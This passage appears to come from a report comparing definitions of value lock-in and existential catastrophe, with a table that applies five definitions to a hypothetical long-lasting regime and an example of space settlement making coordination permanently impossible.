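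Writers on lock-in disagree about permanence too. In a passage that Forethought quotes, Ord describes lock-in as making important aspects of civilisation's future "almost impossible to change". Forethought avoids this wording because whether change is possible depends on who would make it. MacAskill gives the example of rulers who could change society at any time but never will. Forethought instead asks whether an event greatly reduces uncertainty about the long-run future. It counts a lock-in of values that lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how good the future is, even if the lock-in ends when aliens arrive after a billion years.

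The table applies five definitions to a regime that fixes the world's values and has a constant one-in-ten-million chance of falling each year. The regime is certain to fall eventually, but lasts ten million years on average if nothing else ends it.

| Definition | What it requires | Does the regime qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's existential catastrophe | A permanent and drastic loss of potential | Only if civilisation never recovers from it |
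| Existential catastrophe in Cotton-Barratt and Ord | The loss of a large fraction of expected value | Yes, unless civilisation would otherwise last far longer than ten million years |
| Value lock-in in Forethought | Values outside a narrow range become very unlikely, for at least millions of years | Probably |
| Persistent effects in *Persistent Path-Dependence* | Effects that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's life | Yes, unless civilisation would last far longer than the regime |
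| Lock-in in *Beyond Existential Risk* | A state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave | Only if civilisation is very likely to end first |

A regime can also lock in part of the future without lasting long itself. Forethought gives the example of independent groups sending settlers into space in different directions, which makes worldwide coordination permanently impossible. A world government that lasted only a century could cause this by choosing who went and where. Its hazard of exit would be high, but the settlers would remain dispersed after it fell.
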